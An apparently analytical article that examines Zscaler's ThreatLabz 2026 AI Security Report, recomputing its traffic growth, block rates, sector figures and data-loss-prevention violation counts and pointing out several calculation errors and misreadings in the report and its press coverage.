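# Zscaler's 2026 research on company AI use and growing attack surfaces

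## What Zscaler published and how it gathers its data

Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* is a 48-page study of how companies used artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025 and the resulting security risks. Zscaler is an American company that filters other companies' internet traffic. Its research team, ThreatLabz, hunts for new threats and analyses malware (malicious software). For this edition of the annual study, the team analysed 989.3 billion web requests to AI services, ran simulated attacks on companies' AI systems, and examined malware that showed signs of having been made with AI. It concludes that AI has widened the attack surface of the companies that adopt it, and that attackers were quick to follow.

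Morningstar's *Zscaler Inc*, an investors' profile, divides the company's business into two main products. Zscaler Internet Access controls how a customer's staff reach outside websites and applications, and Zscaler Private Access does the same for the customer's internal ones. Both belong to a platform called the Zero Trust Exchange. "Zero trust" is a design that checks every request for access, wherever in the network it comes from. Pulse 2.0's *Zscaler* puts revenue for the year to July 2026 at $3.35 billion, up 25%.

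Zscaler published the report on 27 January 2026. In the original press release, Zscaler (2026) reported that AI traffic had grown 91% over the year. The company revised that calculation in February, and the release now on its website has 83% in the headline and a correction note at the foot (Zscaler, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Threats Loom as Enterprise Usage Jumps 91%* (2026) still has the old figure in its title. Zscaler (2026) also repeated it to investors in an earnings release on 26 February, which may have come before the correction, since the correction note gives only the month. Copies of the first English edition of the report have 91.2%, while the Japanese edition has 83.3% (Zscaler, 2026). All of these figures refer to the same 989.3 billion requests.

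### The three claims in ITPro's account

In February the trade site ITPro covered the report and interviewed Deepen Desai, who leads Zscaler's security research. ITPro's *‘They are able to move fast now’* describes Desai as Zscaler's former chief security officer, but eSecurity Planet's *Zenith Live Conference 2026* (2026) says he held that title in mid-2026.

The article makes three claims. Employees are trying out AI tools that their employers have not approved, known as shadow AI, and security teams cannot see what data leaves the company that way. Attackers have started to build malware with AI, and Desai's researchers recognise it partly by the comments that AI coding tools leave in the code. Attacks are also getting faster, because AI makes attackers more efficient, as it does everyone else.

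The claims share the idea that two trends make each other worse. Companies are adding AI tools faster than they can supervise them, which gives attackers more places to try, and AI helps attackers try them sooner. ITPro concludes that the time needed to compromise a company is "plunging". Showing a decline would require an earlier and a later measurement, but the article gives only one, a median of 16 minutes, which comes from Zscaler's own tests of AI systems rather than real break-ins. The emphasis on shadow AI is also partly ITPro's. In the report, Zscaler calls approved AI the primary risk because approved tools account for most of the activity.

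An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could get into a system or get data out of it. For example, an attacker could try to break into a small accounting firm's website, guess the password to its shared mailbox, or trick its staff by email. If the firm then adds an AI assistant that reads the mailbox and drafts replies, the assistant's vendor may hold text from clients' letters, which a break-in at the vendor could expose. Anyone who can email the firm can also send the assistant text written to mislead it. The assistant therefore enlarges the firm's attack surface, even if nobody ever attacks the firm.

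Zscaler counts web requests and the applications they go to, rather than points of this sort. It treats growth in requests and applications as evidence of a growing attack surface. I expect the attack surface is growing, since more AI tools generally mean more ways in, but growth in these counts doesn't measure how much it has grown. If the accounting firm's assistant handles twice as many emails next year, its requests may double while the ways in stay the same.

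### How the traffic reaches Zscaler

Encryption now covers more than 90% of web traffic. It hides the content from anyone between the browser and the website, including an employer who wants to know whether staff are pasting customer records into a chatbot. Inline inspection gets round this by routing the traffic through a checkpoint that can decrypt, read and block it. Zscaler (2022), in a technical guide for customers, and Zscaler's *About SSL Inspection*, a help page, describe the sequence. For an employee who opens a chatbot on a company laptop, it runs as follows:

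1. The company has prepared the laptop in advance. A small program sends the laptop's web traffic to Zscaler, and a root certificate tells the browser to trust any certificate that Zscaler signs. (A certificate is the digital document with which a website proves its identity.)
2. The employee's browser asks for a secure connection to the chatbot. The request goes to a nearby Zscaler server instead.
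3. The Zscaler server opens its own secure connection to the chatbot and checks the chatbot's certificate.
4. It then creates a substitute certificate in the chatbot's name, signs it, and sends it to the browser. The browser accepts it because of the root certificate.
5. Two encrypted connections now meet at the Zscaler server. The server decrypts what the employee types, checks it against the company's rules, and either blocks it or encrypts it again and passes it on. The chatbot's answer returns by the same route.

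This is the same technique as a "man-in-the-middle" attack, and Zscaler uses that name for it, but here the company that owns the laptop has agreed to it.

According to Zscaler, the checkpoint can read only the domain (the website's name) unless it decrypts the traffic, which exposes the full address and everything sent in either direction. Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which checks outgoing content against rules about sensitive data, therefore works only on decrypted traffic. Counting visits to a chatbot's domain does not require decryption, and Pergament and Moldenhauer (2022) write in *SSL Inspection Comes with Great Responsibility* that Zscaler logs decrypted, undecrypted and failed connections alike.

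The report counts AI/ML transactions. A transaction is one web request to an address that Zscaler classes as AI or machine learning, whether company policy allowed or blocked it, so the count is not a measure of prompts, users or tasks. Opening a chatbot's page can set off many requests before the user types anything, and a writing assistant that checks text during typing can send them all day. Across about 9,000 organisations, the total averages roughly 300,000 transactions per organisation per day, which fits the "hundreds of thousands" in the research team's own summary, *AI is Now Default Enterprise Accelerator* (Desai, Bates and Shanker, 2026).

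Zscaler counts AI and machine learning together because it says company AI systems rely on machine-learning models, so its table of leading applications includes marketing-video software as well as ChatGPT. About two-thirds of the transactions went to applications that Zscaler could name. The rest went to sites that its own classifier judged to be AI-related from their text, images and other signals, and ThreatLabz left those transactions out of most of its later analysis. The report includes no error rate for the classifier, so the total of 989.3 billion transactions is less certain than such a precise figure suggests.

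### What the checkpoint misses

An employee who photographs a contract with a personal phone and asks a chatbot about it over the mobile network sends nothing through Zscaler. The company knows about this gap, and Desai and colleagues write that people whose employers block AI tools often turn to personal accounts and unapproved alternatives. Zscaler also announced in its February earnings release that it had bought SquareX, whose browser extensions protect personal and other devices that the employer does not manage.

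Some traffic passes through the checkpoint unread. Zscaler recommends that customers decrypt everything, but its guide allows for exceptions:

- Banking and healthcare sites, usually for legal or privacy reasons.
- Certain parts of Microsoft 365 that have trouble under inspection.
- Applications with "certificate pinning", which accept only their maker's certificate and reject Zscaler's substitute. Microsoft gives the same advice about its own inspection service: the connection fails unless the customer exempts the application.

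Programmers' tools are a particular problem because some packages ignore the computer's normal list of trusted certificates and so do not trust Zscaler's, according to its guide for software developers. Engineering departments produced 48.9% of the AI traffic that ThreatLabz assigned to departments, so a failure to inspect traffic from these tools could be a significant gap. It would not necessarily let data out uninspected, because Zscaler's standard advice is to block traffic that the checkpoint cannot inspect. The report does not give the share of AI traffic that customers decrypted.

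The data covers only Zscaler customers, so it leaves out other companies, such as small firms whose staff use AI with no filter. The 9,000 organisations are mostly larger businesses, and all of them use a service that controls web traffic. They probably block more AI use than companies in general, and they probably know more about the AI their staff use.

### Three bodies of evidence

Besides the traffic records, Zscaler draws on malware case studies and red-team tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

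| Evidence | Size | Period | ITPro's claim that it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic records | 989.3 billion transactions, about 9,000 organisations | January–December 2025, compared with 2024; June–December 2025 for DLP and country data | Shadow AI |
| Red-team tests | 25 or more company environments, over 222,000 attempted attacks | Not stated | Faster attacks |
| Malware case studies | Two campaigns | Not stated | New malware |

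The press release and most of the coverage open with the figure of nearly a trillion transactions, but that figure supports only the findings about use, data volumes and blocking. The test results come from a group of environments equal to about 0.3% of the number of organisations in the traffic data. The report's two-sentence note on method covers only the traffic. It does not explain how Zscaler chose the environments to test, and companies that ask for such a test may differ from those that do not. Lagonsin (2026), in *Zscaler unveils AI Security Suite to close visibility gap*, pointed out that Zscaler's product announcement used the 16-minute result without giving a sample size. The two malware campaigns can show that attackers use AI to write code, but not how many do.

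The counts of DLP violations cover seven months, while the totals for transactions and terabytes cover twelve, so dividing violations by either total gives a rate that is too low. The chart of AI use by department stops in November and is labeled "preliminary data".

### Zscaler's commercial interest

Zscaler sells the protection that the report recommends. The report's best practices include inline inspection and zero trust, and the three pages before the note on method describe Zscaler's products. On the day of publication, Zscaler (2026) launched an AI Security Suite and cited the report's test results as a reason companies need one. Zscaler therefore benefits when readers find the numbers alarming, and it chose which numbers to put in the headlines.

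The same business also makes the data possible. Very few organisations can watch AI traffic across thousands of companies, and most of those that can are security vendors or the AI companies themselves. A survey can reach firms outside Zscaler's customer base, but it depends on what people remember and are willing to admit, which is a serious weakness when the subject is unapproved software. Other vendors' data offer a comparison. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on a base of more than 625,000 customers, including investigations of real incidents. Although Sophos has a similar reason to stress the danger, it found that AI was mostly speeding up familiar kinds of attack, with limited evidence of entirely new ones.

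## How much AI traffic grew and how much was blocked

In 2025 Zscaler's customers made 989.3 billion AI/ML transactions, and company policy blocked 39.2% of them, or about 388 billion. The 2026 edition does not give the 2024 total, but it can be calculated from the growth rate. The original rate of 91.2% implies about 517 billion transactions in 2024 (989.3 ÷ 1.912), and the corrected rate of 83.3% implies about 540 billion, or 541 billion if rounded to 83%.

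Zscaler's correction note doesn't explain its "revised calculation," but the corrected figure probably compares two full calendar years. Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2025 AI Security Report* (2025), the previous edition, counted 536.5 billion transactions between February and December 2024, and Zscaler (2024) gave a figure of 3.1 billion for January. These add up to 539.6 billion, and 989.3 billion is 83.3% more than that. The corrected figure is the better one to use, and I can't reproduce the 517 billion from any published total.

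Monthly traffic fluctuated widely in 2024, although the 2026 edition describes the rise as "steep and steady". It went from 3.7 billion transactions in February to 82.7 billion in July, then fell to 49 billion in December. In 2025, traffic averaged 82.4 billion transactions a month, slightly below the July 2024 peak.

### Grammarly's share of the growth

Grammarly, which corrects and rewrites text, accounted for about 59% of the increase. Its traffic rose from 62.5 billion transactions to 327.3 billion. Without Grammarly, AI traffic grew by about 39%, from 477 billion transactions to 662 billion.

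| Application | 2024, February–December (billions) | 2025 (billions) | Blocked in 2025 (billions) | Block rate in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammarly | 62.5 | 327.3 | 171.2 | 52% |
| ChatGPT | 113.9 | 120.2 | 5.7 | 5% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 31.6 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 16% |
| All other AI traffic | 328.6 | 516.3 | 206.8 | 40% |
| Total | 536.5 | 989.3 | 387.8 | 39% |

The last two rows, the block rates and the blocked total are calculated from Zscaler's figures. The missing January data makes little difference because traffic was still so low then.

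ChatGPT's transactions rose by only 6%, and Microsoft Copilot's fell by 19%, but these figures are not a reliable measure of how much people used the two tools. The 2025 edition put ChatGPT at 90.7 billion transactions in the first half of 2024, which leaves only about 23 billion for the second half. Yet the same page describes ChatGPT's popularity as showing "no signs of waning", so the drop of three-quarters needs some explanation other than a change in use. A website redesign could change how many requests each visit triggers, or Zscaler could have changed how it assigns requests to ChatGPT, though these are guesses.

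The 83% growth rate compares all of Zscaler's AI traffic in each year, rather than traffic from the same group of companies. A company that became a customer in 2025 adds its AI traffic to the total even if its staff had used AI just as much the year before. Neither edition adjusts for this, so some of the increase may reflect growth in Zscaler's own business.

### Requests that nobody typed

Software can send web requests without the user asking it to. Grammarly's suggestions appear as the user types on different websites, according to Superhuman's *Grammarly's browser extension user guide*. An employee may write ten emails with the extension on without ever deciding to "use AI", while a ChatGPT user has to open the site and enter a question. I therefore expect Grammarly to produce far more requests per person, and its lead over ChatGPT to be weak evidence of which tool receives more sensitive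 material.

Blocking could inflate the count further. A program running in the background may keep retrying a blocked site all day, where a person may give up after a second try, and each attempt would count as another blocked transaction. Zscaler does not publish the number of retries, and I found no evidence on how Grammarly's software behaves when a company blocks it. But repeated attempts are a plausible reason why more than half of Grammarly's requests were blocked.

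Background software can generate a lot of traffic. *macOS Create Cloud app hammering DNS for polka.typekit.com* (2022), a university employee's post on Adobe's user forum, reports that several Macs each looked up the same server's address about 20 million times in 24 hours. The lookups stopped when the employee logged out of Adobe's Creative Cloud app. At that rate, two dozen Macs would match Grammarly's 171 billion blocked requests in a year. However, address lookups do not count as transactions under Zscaler's service agreement, so the case shows only how much traffic a few machines can generate.

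### Did companies block more or less?

Zscaler's published block rate rose from 18.5% in the 2024 edition to 59.9% in the 2025 edition, then fell to 39.2% in the 2026 edition. That last edition says that companies "tightened the reins" on AI, while Desai and colleagues acknowledge that overall blocking declined. The share of traffic blocked fell, but the number of blocked requests rose by about 20%, from 321.9 billion to 388 billion.

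Much of the 2024 figure may have had little to do with AI. The 2025 edition attributes 68% of blocked AI "domain transactions" to adobe.io, which it describes as Adobe's platform for developers. Adobe's *Blocking HTTPS Endpoints*, a guide for network administrators, lists adobe.io addresses that Acrobat, Adobe's PDF software, contacts for licensing, notifications, search and analytics. A laptop with Acrobat installed could therefore contact adobe.io when nobody was using an AI feature. If Zscaler classed those addresses as AI, it would have counted each blocked connection to them as a blocked AI transaction.

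If the 68% applies to all blocked traffic, adobe.io accounted for about 219 billion of the 322 billion requests blocked in 2024. Leaving those requests out would lower that year's block rate from 60% to about 32%, and the apparent decline in blocking might have been an increase. A fair comparison would also remove any adobe.io requests from the 2025 data, but the 2026 edition doesn't list blocked domains.

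I'm wary of relying on the 68% because it's unclear what total these percentages are based on. The 2025 edition also attributes 54% of "total blocks" to ChatGPT. That would be about 174 billion requests, but ChatGPT requests totaled only 114 billion, so the 54% must be a share of some smaller group, perhaps blocks of named applications.

For individual applications in 2025, block rates are more informative than the ranking by number of blocked requests. Zscaler lists ChatGPT as the third most-blocked application, but customers let through more than 95% of its requests, so companies were evidently much more willing to let staff use it than the ranking suggests. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, ranks second. It must therefore have had more than 5.7 billion of its 11.3 billion requests blocked, a rate above 50%.

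The ten most-blocked applications account for at most about 217 billion blocked requests. The remaining requests, at least 170 billion or 44% of the total, went to unnamed destinations. Most of these were probably sites that only Zscaler's classifier had labelled as AI. If the classifier is often wrong about them, the overall block rate could be a very inaccurate measure of AI policy.

### The sector table

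The 2026 edition has a table of nine industry groups with a column headed "% of AI Transactions Blocked", which lists 39.1% for finance and insurance, 22.1% for manufacturing and 0.6% for education. The text presents these figures as block rates, with finance blocking about 40% of its AI traffic and education less than 1%.

The column shows how all blocked AI transactions were divided among the sectors, as the table's title, "Share of blocked AI transactions by vertical", indicates. It can't show the block rate within each sector. The numbers add up to exactly 100%, which block rates have no reason to do. The highest is 39.1%, but the block rate for all sectors together is 39.2%, and an average can't be higher than every number that goes into it. Weighting the column by each sector's traffic gives an overall block rate of only 18%.

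The actual block rates can be recovered from the report's totals. For finance:

1. Finance made 23.3% of all transactions: 0.233 × 989.3 billion = 230.5 billion.
2. It had 39.1% of all blocked transactions: 0.391 × 387.8 billion = 151.6 billion.
3. Its block rate was therefore 151.6 ÷ 230.5, or about 66%.

The same calculation for every sector gives:

| Sector | Share of all AI traffic | Share of blocked AI traffic | Recomputed block rate |
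| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance and insurance | 23.3% | 39.1% | 66% |
| Healthcare | 7.2% | 8.5% | 46% |
| Manufacturing | 19.5% | 22.1% | 44% |
| Government | 3.8% | 4.0% | 41% |
| Services | 17.3% | 13.5% | 31% |
| Others | 4.8% | 3.4% | 28% |
| Retail and wholesale | 5.0% | 2.0% | 16% |
| Technology and communication | 17.4% | 6.8% | 15% |
| Education | 1.6% | 0.6% | 15% |

These rates assume that both columns cover all AI traffic. The first column does, since the report gives finance 230 billion transactions and education nearly 16 billion, which match their shares of the 989.3 billion total. I can't confirm this for the blocked column. If it covers only named applications, the rates would change, but the sectors would stay in the same order. Because of rounding, education's rate could be anywhere from 13% to 16%.

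The misreading leads Zscaler to some wrong conclusions. It says technology companies blocked about 7% of their AI traffic, "notably higher than many other industries", but their recomputed rate is among the three lowest. It also says AI use in education grew with very little friction, although schools and universities blocked roughly one request in seven.

The 2025 edition made the same mistake with healthcare. It treated 10.8%, the sector's share of all blocked AI/ML traffic, as its block rate and concluded that healthcare organisations were "lagging in securing AI tools". The recomputed block rate for healthcare in 2024 is about 67%, above the 60% for all sectors. The 2025 edition read the column correctly once, on its manufacturing page, which says the sector "accounts for 19.2% of blocked AI/ML traffic". Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AIセキュリティレポート* (2026), the Japanese edition with the corrected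 growth rate, repeats the misreading.

Comparisons between years are less reliable for small sectors. The 2026 edition reports that education's traffic grew by 184%, which implies about 5.6 billion transactions in 2024. The 2025 edition put education at 0.3% of the traffic, or about 1.6 billion transactions. Zscaler may have moved some customers between sectors, so part of any sector's growth could come from relabelling.

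### Why nearly every country beat the global average

Zscaler's country figures seem hard to reconcile with its global growth rate of 83%. Among the 20 countries with the most AI traffic, 19 had growth above that rate, including the United States at 106%, India at 310% and China at 535%. Only Germany, at 62%, was below it. The ten largest countries account for three-quarters of the traffic, and their combined traffic grew by about 142%, so traffic in the rest of the world would have had to barely grow for the global rate to be 83%.

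Different time periods are the likely explanation. The global rate compares full years, but the country data cover only June to December 2025 and, in the previous edition, July to December 2024.

The published figures for the United States, India and Canada each imply a world total of about 230 billion transactions in the earlier period, which suggests that Zscaler measured growth from the country data in its previous edition, or something very close to it. For example, the United States made 218.9 billion transactions in the 2025 window. Dividing by its growth factor gives about 106 billion for the earlier period. The 2025 edition gave the country 46.2% of the traffic, so the world total would have been about 230 billion.

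The 2025 country table implies a world total of about 582 billion, which would mean growth of about 153%. That figure is consistent with the country rates, some of which are above it and others, including the United States rate, below it. But if Zscaler did compare seven months of 2025 with six months of 2024, the extra month would add about a sixth to every country's 2025 total. Average monthly traffic would then have grown by about 117%.

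Traffic may have hardly grown during 2025. If the table covers all AI traffic, the monthly average was 81 billion transactions from January to May and 83 billion from June to December. Most of the increase over 2024 would then have happened by the spring.

### What the counts say about exposure

Allowed requests matter more than the total to a company worried about its data, because a blocked request does not deliver its contents to the AI service. Zscaler does not give a growth rate for allowed traffic, but subtracting blocked requests from the total shows that allowed requests rose from at most 218 billion in 2024 to about 601 billion in 2025. That is an increase of roughly 176%, more than twice the headline growth rate.

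Allowed traffic in 2025 was slightly more than double the 2024 level, even after subtracting Grammarly's allowed requests (about 156 billion) from the 2025 total and nothing from the 2024 total. The headline figure therefore understates the change in allowed traffic.

I think the rise in allowed traffic is the best evidence in the traffic data that exposure increased, but growth in Zscaler's customer base isn't its only weakness. If customers stopped blocking background requests to addresses such as adobe.io, allowed "AI" traffic would have jumped without anyone using more AI. An allowed request may also carry a confidential contract or just load a logo, so the volume of data sent and the DLP violations are better evidence of what was sent. The count of allowed requests also doesn't distinguish approved company accounts from employees' personal ones.

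The number of AI applications is a closer measure of the attack surface, because each new vendor is another possible way in for attackers. The 2026 edition counts more than 3,400 applications, about four times the 800 or more in the previous edition. *AI at Internet Scale*, a Zscaler infographic based on the report, shows the number rising from 875 to 3,500.

Some of that increase may come from better labelling. The share of AI traffic that Zscaler could not match to a named application fell from 53.1% to 33.2% between the two editions, so it seems to have named many sites it previously counted only as "general" AI. Desai and colleagues write that the analysis "now includes" over 3,400 applications, which could reflect either better labelling or real growth.

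Most of these applications also see little use. The 19 in Zscaler's table of leading tools made about 620 billion requests, while the other 3,400 or so made between 41 billion and 226 billion in total, compared with Grammarly's 327 billion. The range is wide because the report's figures for named applications are inconsistent. Their 66.8% share of all traffic implies a total of 661 billion requests, but Grammarly's stated 38.71% share of named-application requests implies 846 billion.

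Zscaler counted 3,400 AI applications across about 9,000 organisations, so any one company may use only a few of them. *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), by Check Point Research, another security vendor, found that organisations used an average of 10 AI applications a month. The two companies have different customers and may define an AI application differently, but Check Point's average is more useful to a security team deciding how many vendors to vet. Zscaler's report gives only the combined total. The median number of applications per customer for both years would show how many a typical customer uses and whether that number has changed.

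## What data went to AI tools

Zscaler reported that 18,033 terabytes of data moved between its customers and AI tools in 2025, 93% more than the year before. It also counted 410 million data loss prevention (DLP) violations for ChatGPT and 242 million for Codeium, a coding assistant, from June to December. The terabyte total includes all data, sensitive or not. The violations are closer to a measure of sensitive data, but they count uploads that the software stopped.

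### The size of 18,033 terabytes

The total averages 2 terabytes per organisation for the year across about 9,000 organisations. That amount would fit on a portable hard drive. The average across all 989.3 billion transactions is about 18 kilobytes per request. This would be roughly 3,000 words of plain text, but web requests also carry cookies and other technical data. Excluding blocked requests raises the average to about 30 kilobytes.

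Some of the 18,033 terabytes may have gone from AI applications to companies. The report's key finding refers to data transferred "to" AI applications, but the explanation beneath it says "between" companies and those applications. If the second wording is right, the total includes the chatbots' answers, the images they generated and the code for their web pages. Zscaler does not separate uploads from downloads, so employees may have sent much less than the total.

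The 93% growth rate is also hard to reconcile with the previous edition, which reported 3,624 terabytes for February to December 2024. An increase from that figure to 18,033 terabytes would be almost 400%, whereas a 93% increase implies about 9,360 terabytes in 2024.

The likely explanation is that some figures cover all AI traffic and others only the applications that Zscaler could name. The 2026 edition's chart gives Grammarly 37.9% of the data and ChatGPT 21.2%. Their volumes, 3,615 and 2,021 terabytes, make up only 20% and 11% of the full total, or 31% together. Working backwards:

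- Grammarly: 3,615 ÷ 0.379 = about 9,540 terabytes.
- ChatGPT: 2,021 ÷ 0.212 = about 9,530 terabytes.

The chart therefore seems to cover about 9,530 terabytes, probably the data sent to named applications. The other 8,500 terabytes would have gone to unnamed sites. The previous edition's total of 3,624 terabytes fits its percentages, so that total probably excluded unnamed sites.

On that reading, data exchanged with named applications grew by about 163%, faster than the headline rate. Grammarly accounts for nearly half of the increase, while ChatGPT's volume grew by 36%. Some of the remaining increase may reflect relabelling.

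### How DLP software recognises sensitive data

DLP software cannot determine what a company considers secret, so it relies on rules. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) lists the traditional methods, including patterns, dictionaries and exact matching. Newer products add classifiers.

- A pattern describes the form of the data, such as nine digits for a US Social Security number. A dictionary does the same job with a list of words, such as the names of diseases.
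- Exact matching compares outgoing text with the company's own records, such as its list of customer account numbers. Fingerprinting extends this to documents, so that the software can recognise a paragraph copied from a confidential contract.
- A classifier is a machine-learning model that has learned from examples what, say, source code or a medical record looks like. It can catch text that matches no pattern, but its verdict is a matter of probability.

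Patterns are easy to set up but prone to false alarms. Almost nine in ten random nine-digit numbers would pass as Social Security numbers, because the format rules out few combinations and has no check digit. A nine-digit order number can set off a false alarm unless the software also looks for nearby words such as "SSN". Payment card numbers have a check digit, which lets a rule reject about nine in ten random numbers.

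False alarms can outnumber real violations even when a rule is fairly accurate. Suppose staff send 100,000 prompts in a month and 100 of them contain customer records. A rule that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 1,089 alerts, of which about 8% are real. Zscaler doesn't give a false-alarm rate for its violation counts.

Zscaler's list of the ten most common violations suggests that some matches were harmless. Names come first, and employees may type them for many reasons. The list also includes two types of public identifier, Japanese company numbers and the US National Provider Identifiers for doctors and clinics.

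The software also misses some data. Akamai points out that employees now share information in screenshots, short snippets and long conversations, where no single message may match a rule. An executive could describe a planned merger in ordinary words that match no pattern on the list.

### What the 410 million violations count

Zscaler defines a violation as an instance in which company policy blocks an attempt to send sensitive information to an AI application. If the rule correctly identified the information as sensitive, the block prevented a leak. A company that turns on a new rule will therefore see more violations and should have fewer leaks.

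Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2025 Data@Risk Report* (2025) is inconsistent about whether the violations it counts were blocked. It describes them as losses that the company's service prevented, but also reports 1.3 million instances in which Social Security numbers "were leaked to AI applications". The counts leave out most of the leaks that did happen, because the software missed them or had no rule against them. An employee can also respond to a block by rewording the prompt.

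The 2026 edition attributes the "overwhelming majority" of violations to ChatGPT. ChatGPT accounts for 58% of violations among the ten tools listed, and it has far more traffic than most of them. The table below divides each tool's violations by its traffic. To match the time periods, it uses seven-twelfths of each tool's annual traffic as an estimate for June to December.

| Tool | Violations, June–December 2025 (millions) | Estimated violations per million transactions |
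| --- | --- | --- |
| Codeium | 242.3 | 9,800 |
| Claude | 14.4 | 8,700 |
| ChatGPT | 410.2 | 5,800 |
| GitHub Copilot | 31.2 | 4,700 |
| Google Gemini | 0.8 | 550 |
| QuillBot | 2.0 | 380 |
| Perplexity | 1.2 | 170 |
| DeepL | 2.0 | 125 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.9 | 125 |

Wordtune, a writing assistant with 5.2 million violations, is missing because Zscaler does not list its traffic.

Codeium and Claude both have higher violation rates than ChatGPT, though Claude's rate is overstated if its traffic grew during the year. Codeium also has about three times as many violations per terabyte as ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot's rate would also exceed ChatGPT's if the table counted only allowed requests, because companies blocked more than half of Copilot's traffic.

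Grammarly exchanged more data than any other named tool but is not among the ten tools with the most violations, so it must have had fewer than Gemini, which ranked tenth with 841,374. Perhaps its requests contain fragments too short to match a rule, or many customers do not inspect its traffic. Either explanation would be more worrying than users being careful about what they send to Grammarly.

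Zscaler takes Codeium's 242 million violations as a sign of growing risk to source code, but at least 100 million of them were for something else, if each violation counts under one type. Source code ranks fifth among the types of violation, so it can account for at most about 142 million of the ten tools' roughly 711 million violations. False alarms are a plausible reason for the others, because programs are full of long numbers and made-up customer records for testing.

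### A 141-fold rise reported as 99%

The 2026 edition counts about 141 times as many violations for ChatGPT as the previous edition and about 5,900 times as many for Codeium, although the new counts cover seven months rather than eleven. The previous counts were 2,915,502 for ChatGPT and 41,041 for Codeium. The 2026 edition lists the increases as 99.3% and 100%, which would mean the counts had only about doubled.

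Zscaler appears to have divided the increase by the new count instead of the old one. For ChatGPT, (410,181,006 − 2,915,502) ÷ 410,181,006 = 99.3%. A percentage calculated this way can't exceed 100.

Risky behaviour probably did not rise 141-fold, since ChatGPT's transactions rose by 6%. Zscaler may have changed what it counts. In the Data@Risk report, 20 million emails containing source code produced 3.2 billion violations, or 160 per email, so Zscaler sometimes counts every match within a message. If it does the same for AI tools, one pasted spreadsheet could add hundreds of violations.

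A new unit may not fully explain the rise, because the increase for Microsoft Copilot was only about sevenfold. Customers may also have extended their DLP rules to more tools. Without knowing what changed, no one can calculate from the two editions how much more sensitive data employees tried to send.

### The same figures in June

Palmer (2026), in the Infosecurity Magazine article *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, presented these numbers as the findings of a new Zscaler report, published on 17 June. The article gives the same 18,033 terabytes, 93% increase and 410 million ChatGPT violations, from the same 989.3 billion transactions. The magazine had already reported all of these figures in its coverage of the January release, so a reader who finds both articles could easily think they describe two studies.

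Palmer also writes that the amount of *sensitive* data employees uploaded had almost doubled, but the 93% refers to all data, including harmless text and possibly the tools' own replies. Zscaler does not publish the volume of sensitive data, so how fast it grew is unknown. Even if every ChatGPT violation came from a separate request, more than 99% of requests to ChatGPT triggered none.

Zscaler's publicity makes it easy to mistake the total data transferred for sensitive data. The press release introduces the terabyte figure under the claim that AI is becoming a "high-volume conduit for sensitive enterprise data", and an infographic shows the total just above a list of "common sensitive data detected". Palmer also repeats the percentages for violations, so the arithmetic error now appears in a second source.

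### What providers do with the data

In early 2026, news outlets reported that an official at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had put internal documents into a public AI tool. The concern was that the agency no longer controlled the documents, although Akamai notes that they were not classified and that no attack was involved. How serious the loss of control is depends largely on how long the provider keeps the text and whether it trains models on it, since a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

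AI providers' rules on training and data retention differ between business and consumer accounts. As of late 2025, OpenAI did not train on data from its business products by default, but it could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked consumers whether it could train on their chats. It would keep the chats for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they refused. The change did not apply to business accounts.

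A court can override these periods. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that consumers had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. Companies that use models through a cloud service have further terms to check. According to Netskope, a security company that competes with Zscaler, Amazon's Bedrock service keeps customers' data isolated and does not use it to train the underlying models, though some models have their own terms.

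A work email address does not guarantee business terms. Akamai, using data from LayerX, a company it recently bought, found that 14.4% of AI conversations under corporate email addresses took place on personal plans. That is about 8% of all AI conversations, since corporate addresses accounted for 53% of them. Akamai writes that providers were training on data from these accounts, but the account type shows only that they might have been, because some users may have opted out.

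Systems other than chatbots also train on user data. Netskope (2026) found that 90% of employees in manufacturing used systems that train on customer or user data. That figure does not measure how much confidential material those systems received or how many employers had negotiated an exemption from training.

### Are AI tools concentrated stores of company secrets?

Zscaler says in its press release that the influx of data has turned Grammarly and ChatGPT into "the world's most concentrated repositories of corporate intelligence". It supports this with the volume of data each tool exchanged with Zscaler's customers, which doesn't measure how much the tools store. If an employee sends ten drafts of the same letter to a writing assistant, the volume goes up tenfold, but the provider learns little more than it would from the last draft alone. Providers also delete some of the text.

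The volumes are modest too, at about 0.4 terabytes per organisation for the year for Grammarly and about 0.2 for ChatGPT. The press release doesn't compare them with the volumes in the email and file-storage services where companies keep their documents, which it would need to do to support the claim.

The Data@Risk report comes closest to comparing AI tools with other channels. For February to December 2024, it counted 4.2 million violations in AI applications and 872 million in other online business software, over 200 times as many. Email had violations in nearly 104 million transactions and file-sharing services in 212 million. These counts use different units and partly reflect where companies had switched on data loss prevention, but they don't suggest that AI tools held the largest store of sensitive data.

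AI tools may have overtaken online business software in violations in 2025, but the figures can't be safely compared. The ten AI tools averaged about 102 million violations a month that year, compared with 79 million for online business software in 2024. Zscaler may not have counted both in the same way, and the rise in ChatGPT's count is implausible.

It is reasonable to call AI providers attractive targets for attackers. A popular provider holds text from thousands of companies, so one break-in could expose many of them. Zscaler also argues that stored prompts reveal context and intent, as when an employee explains why a contract matters before asking for a summary. Neither point shows that AI providers are the biggest or most concentrated targets.

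### Other counts from 2026

Netskope also inspects its customers' traffic, and its figures are more useful for judging a typical company. Its *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026 found that the average organisation had 223 AI-related data violations a month, twice as many as a year earlier. The top quarter of organisations had about 2,100. Zscaler's count for ChatGPT alone works out at roughly 6,500 per organisation per month.

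Much of the gap may come from comparing a mean with a median. Dividing Zscaler's total by 9,000 gives a mean, which a few companies with millions of violations could pull far above the typical level. Netskope's chart descriptions refer to medians, so its "average organisation" is probably the median one. Zscaler may also be counting several matches per message.

In Netskope's later report, with data up to July 2026, violations rose from 44 to 69 a week while prompts rose from 1,498 to 4,731, so violations per thousand prompts fell from about 29 to 15. Employees may have become more careful, but another likely cause is AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools. Netskope says agents drove most of the growth in prompts, and many of those prompts may contain nothing sensitive.

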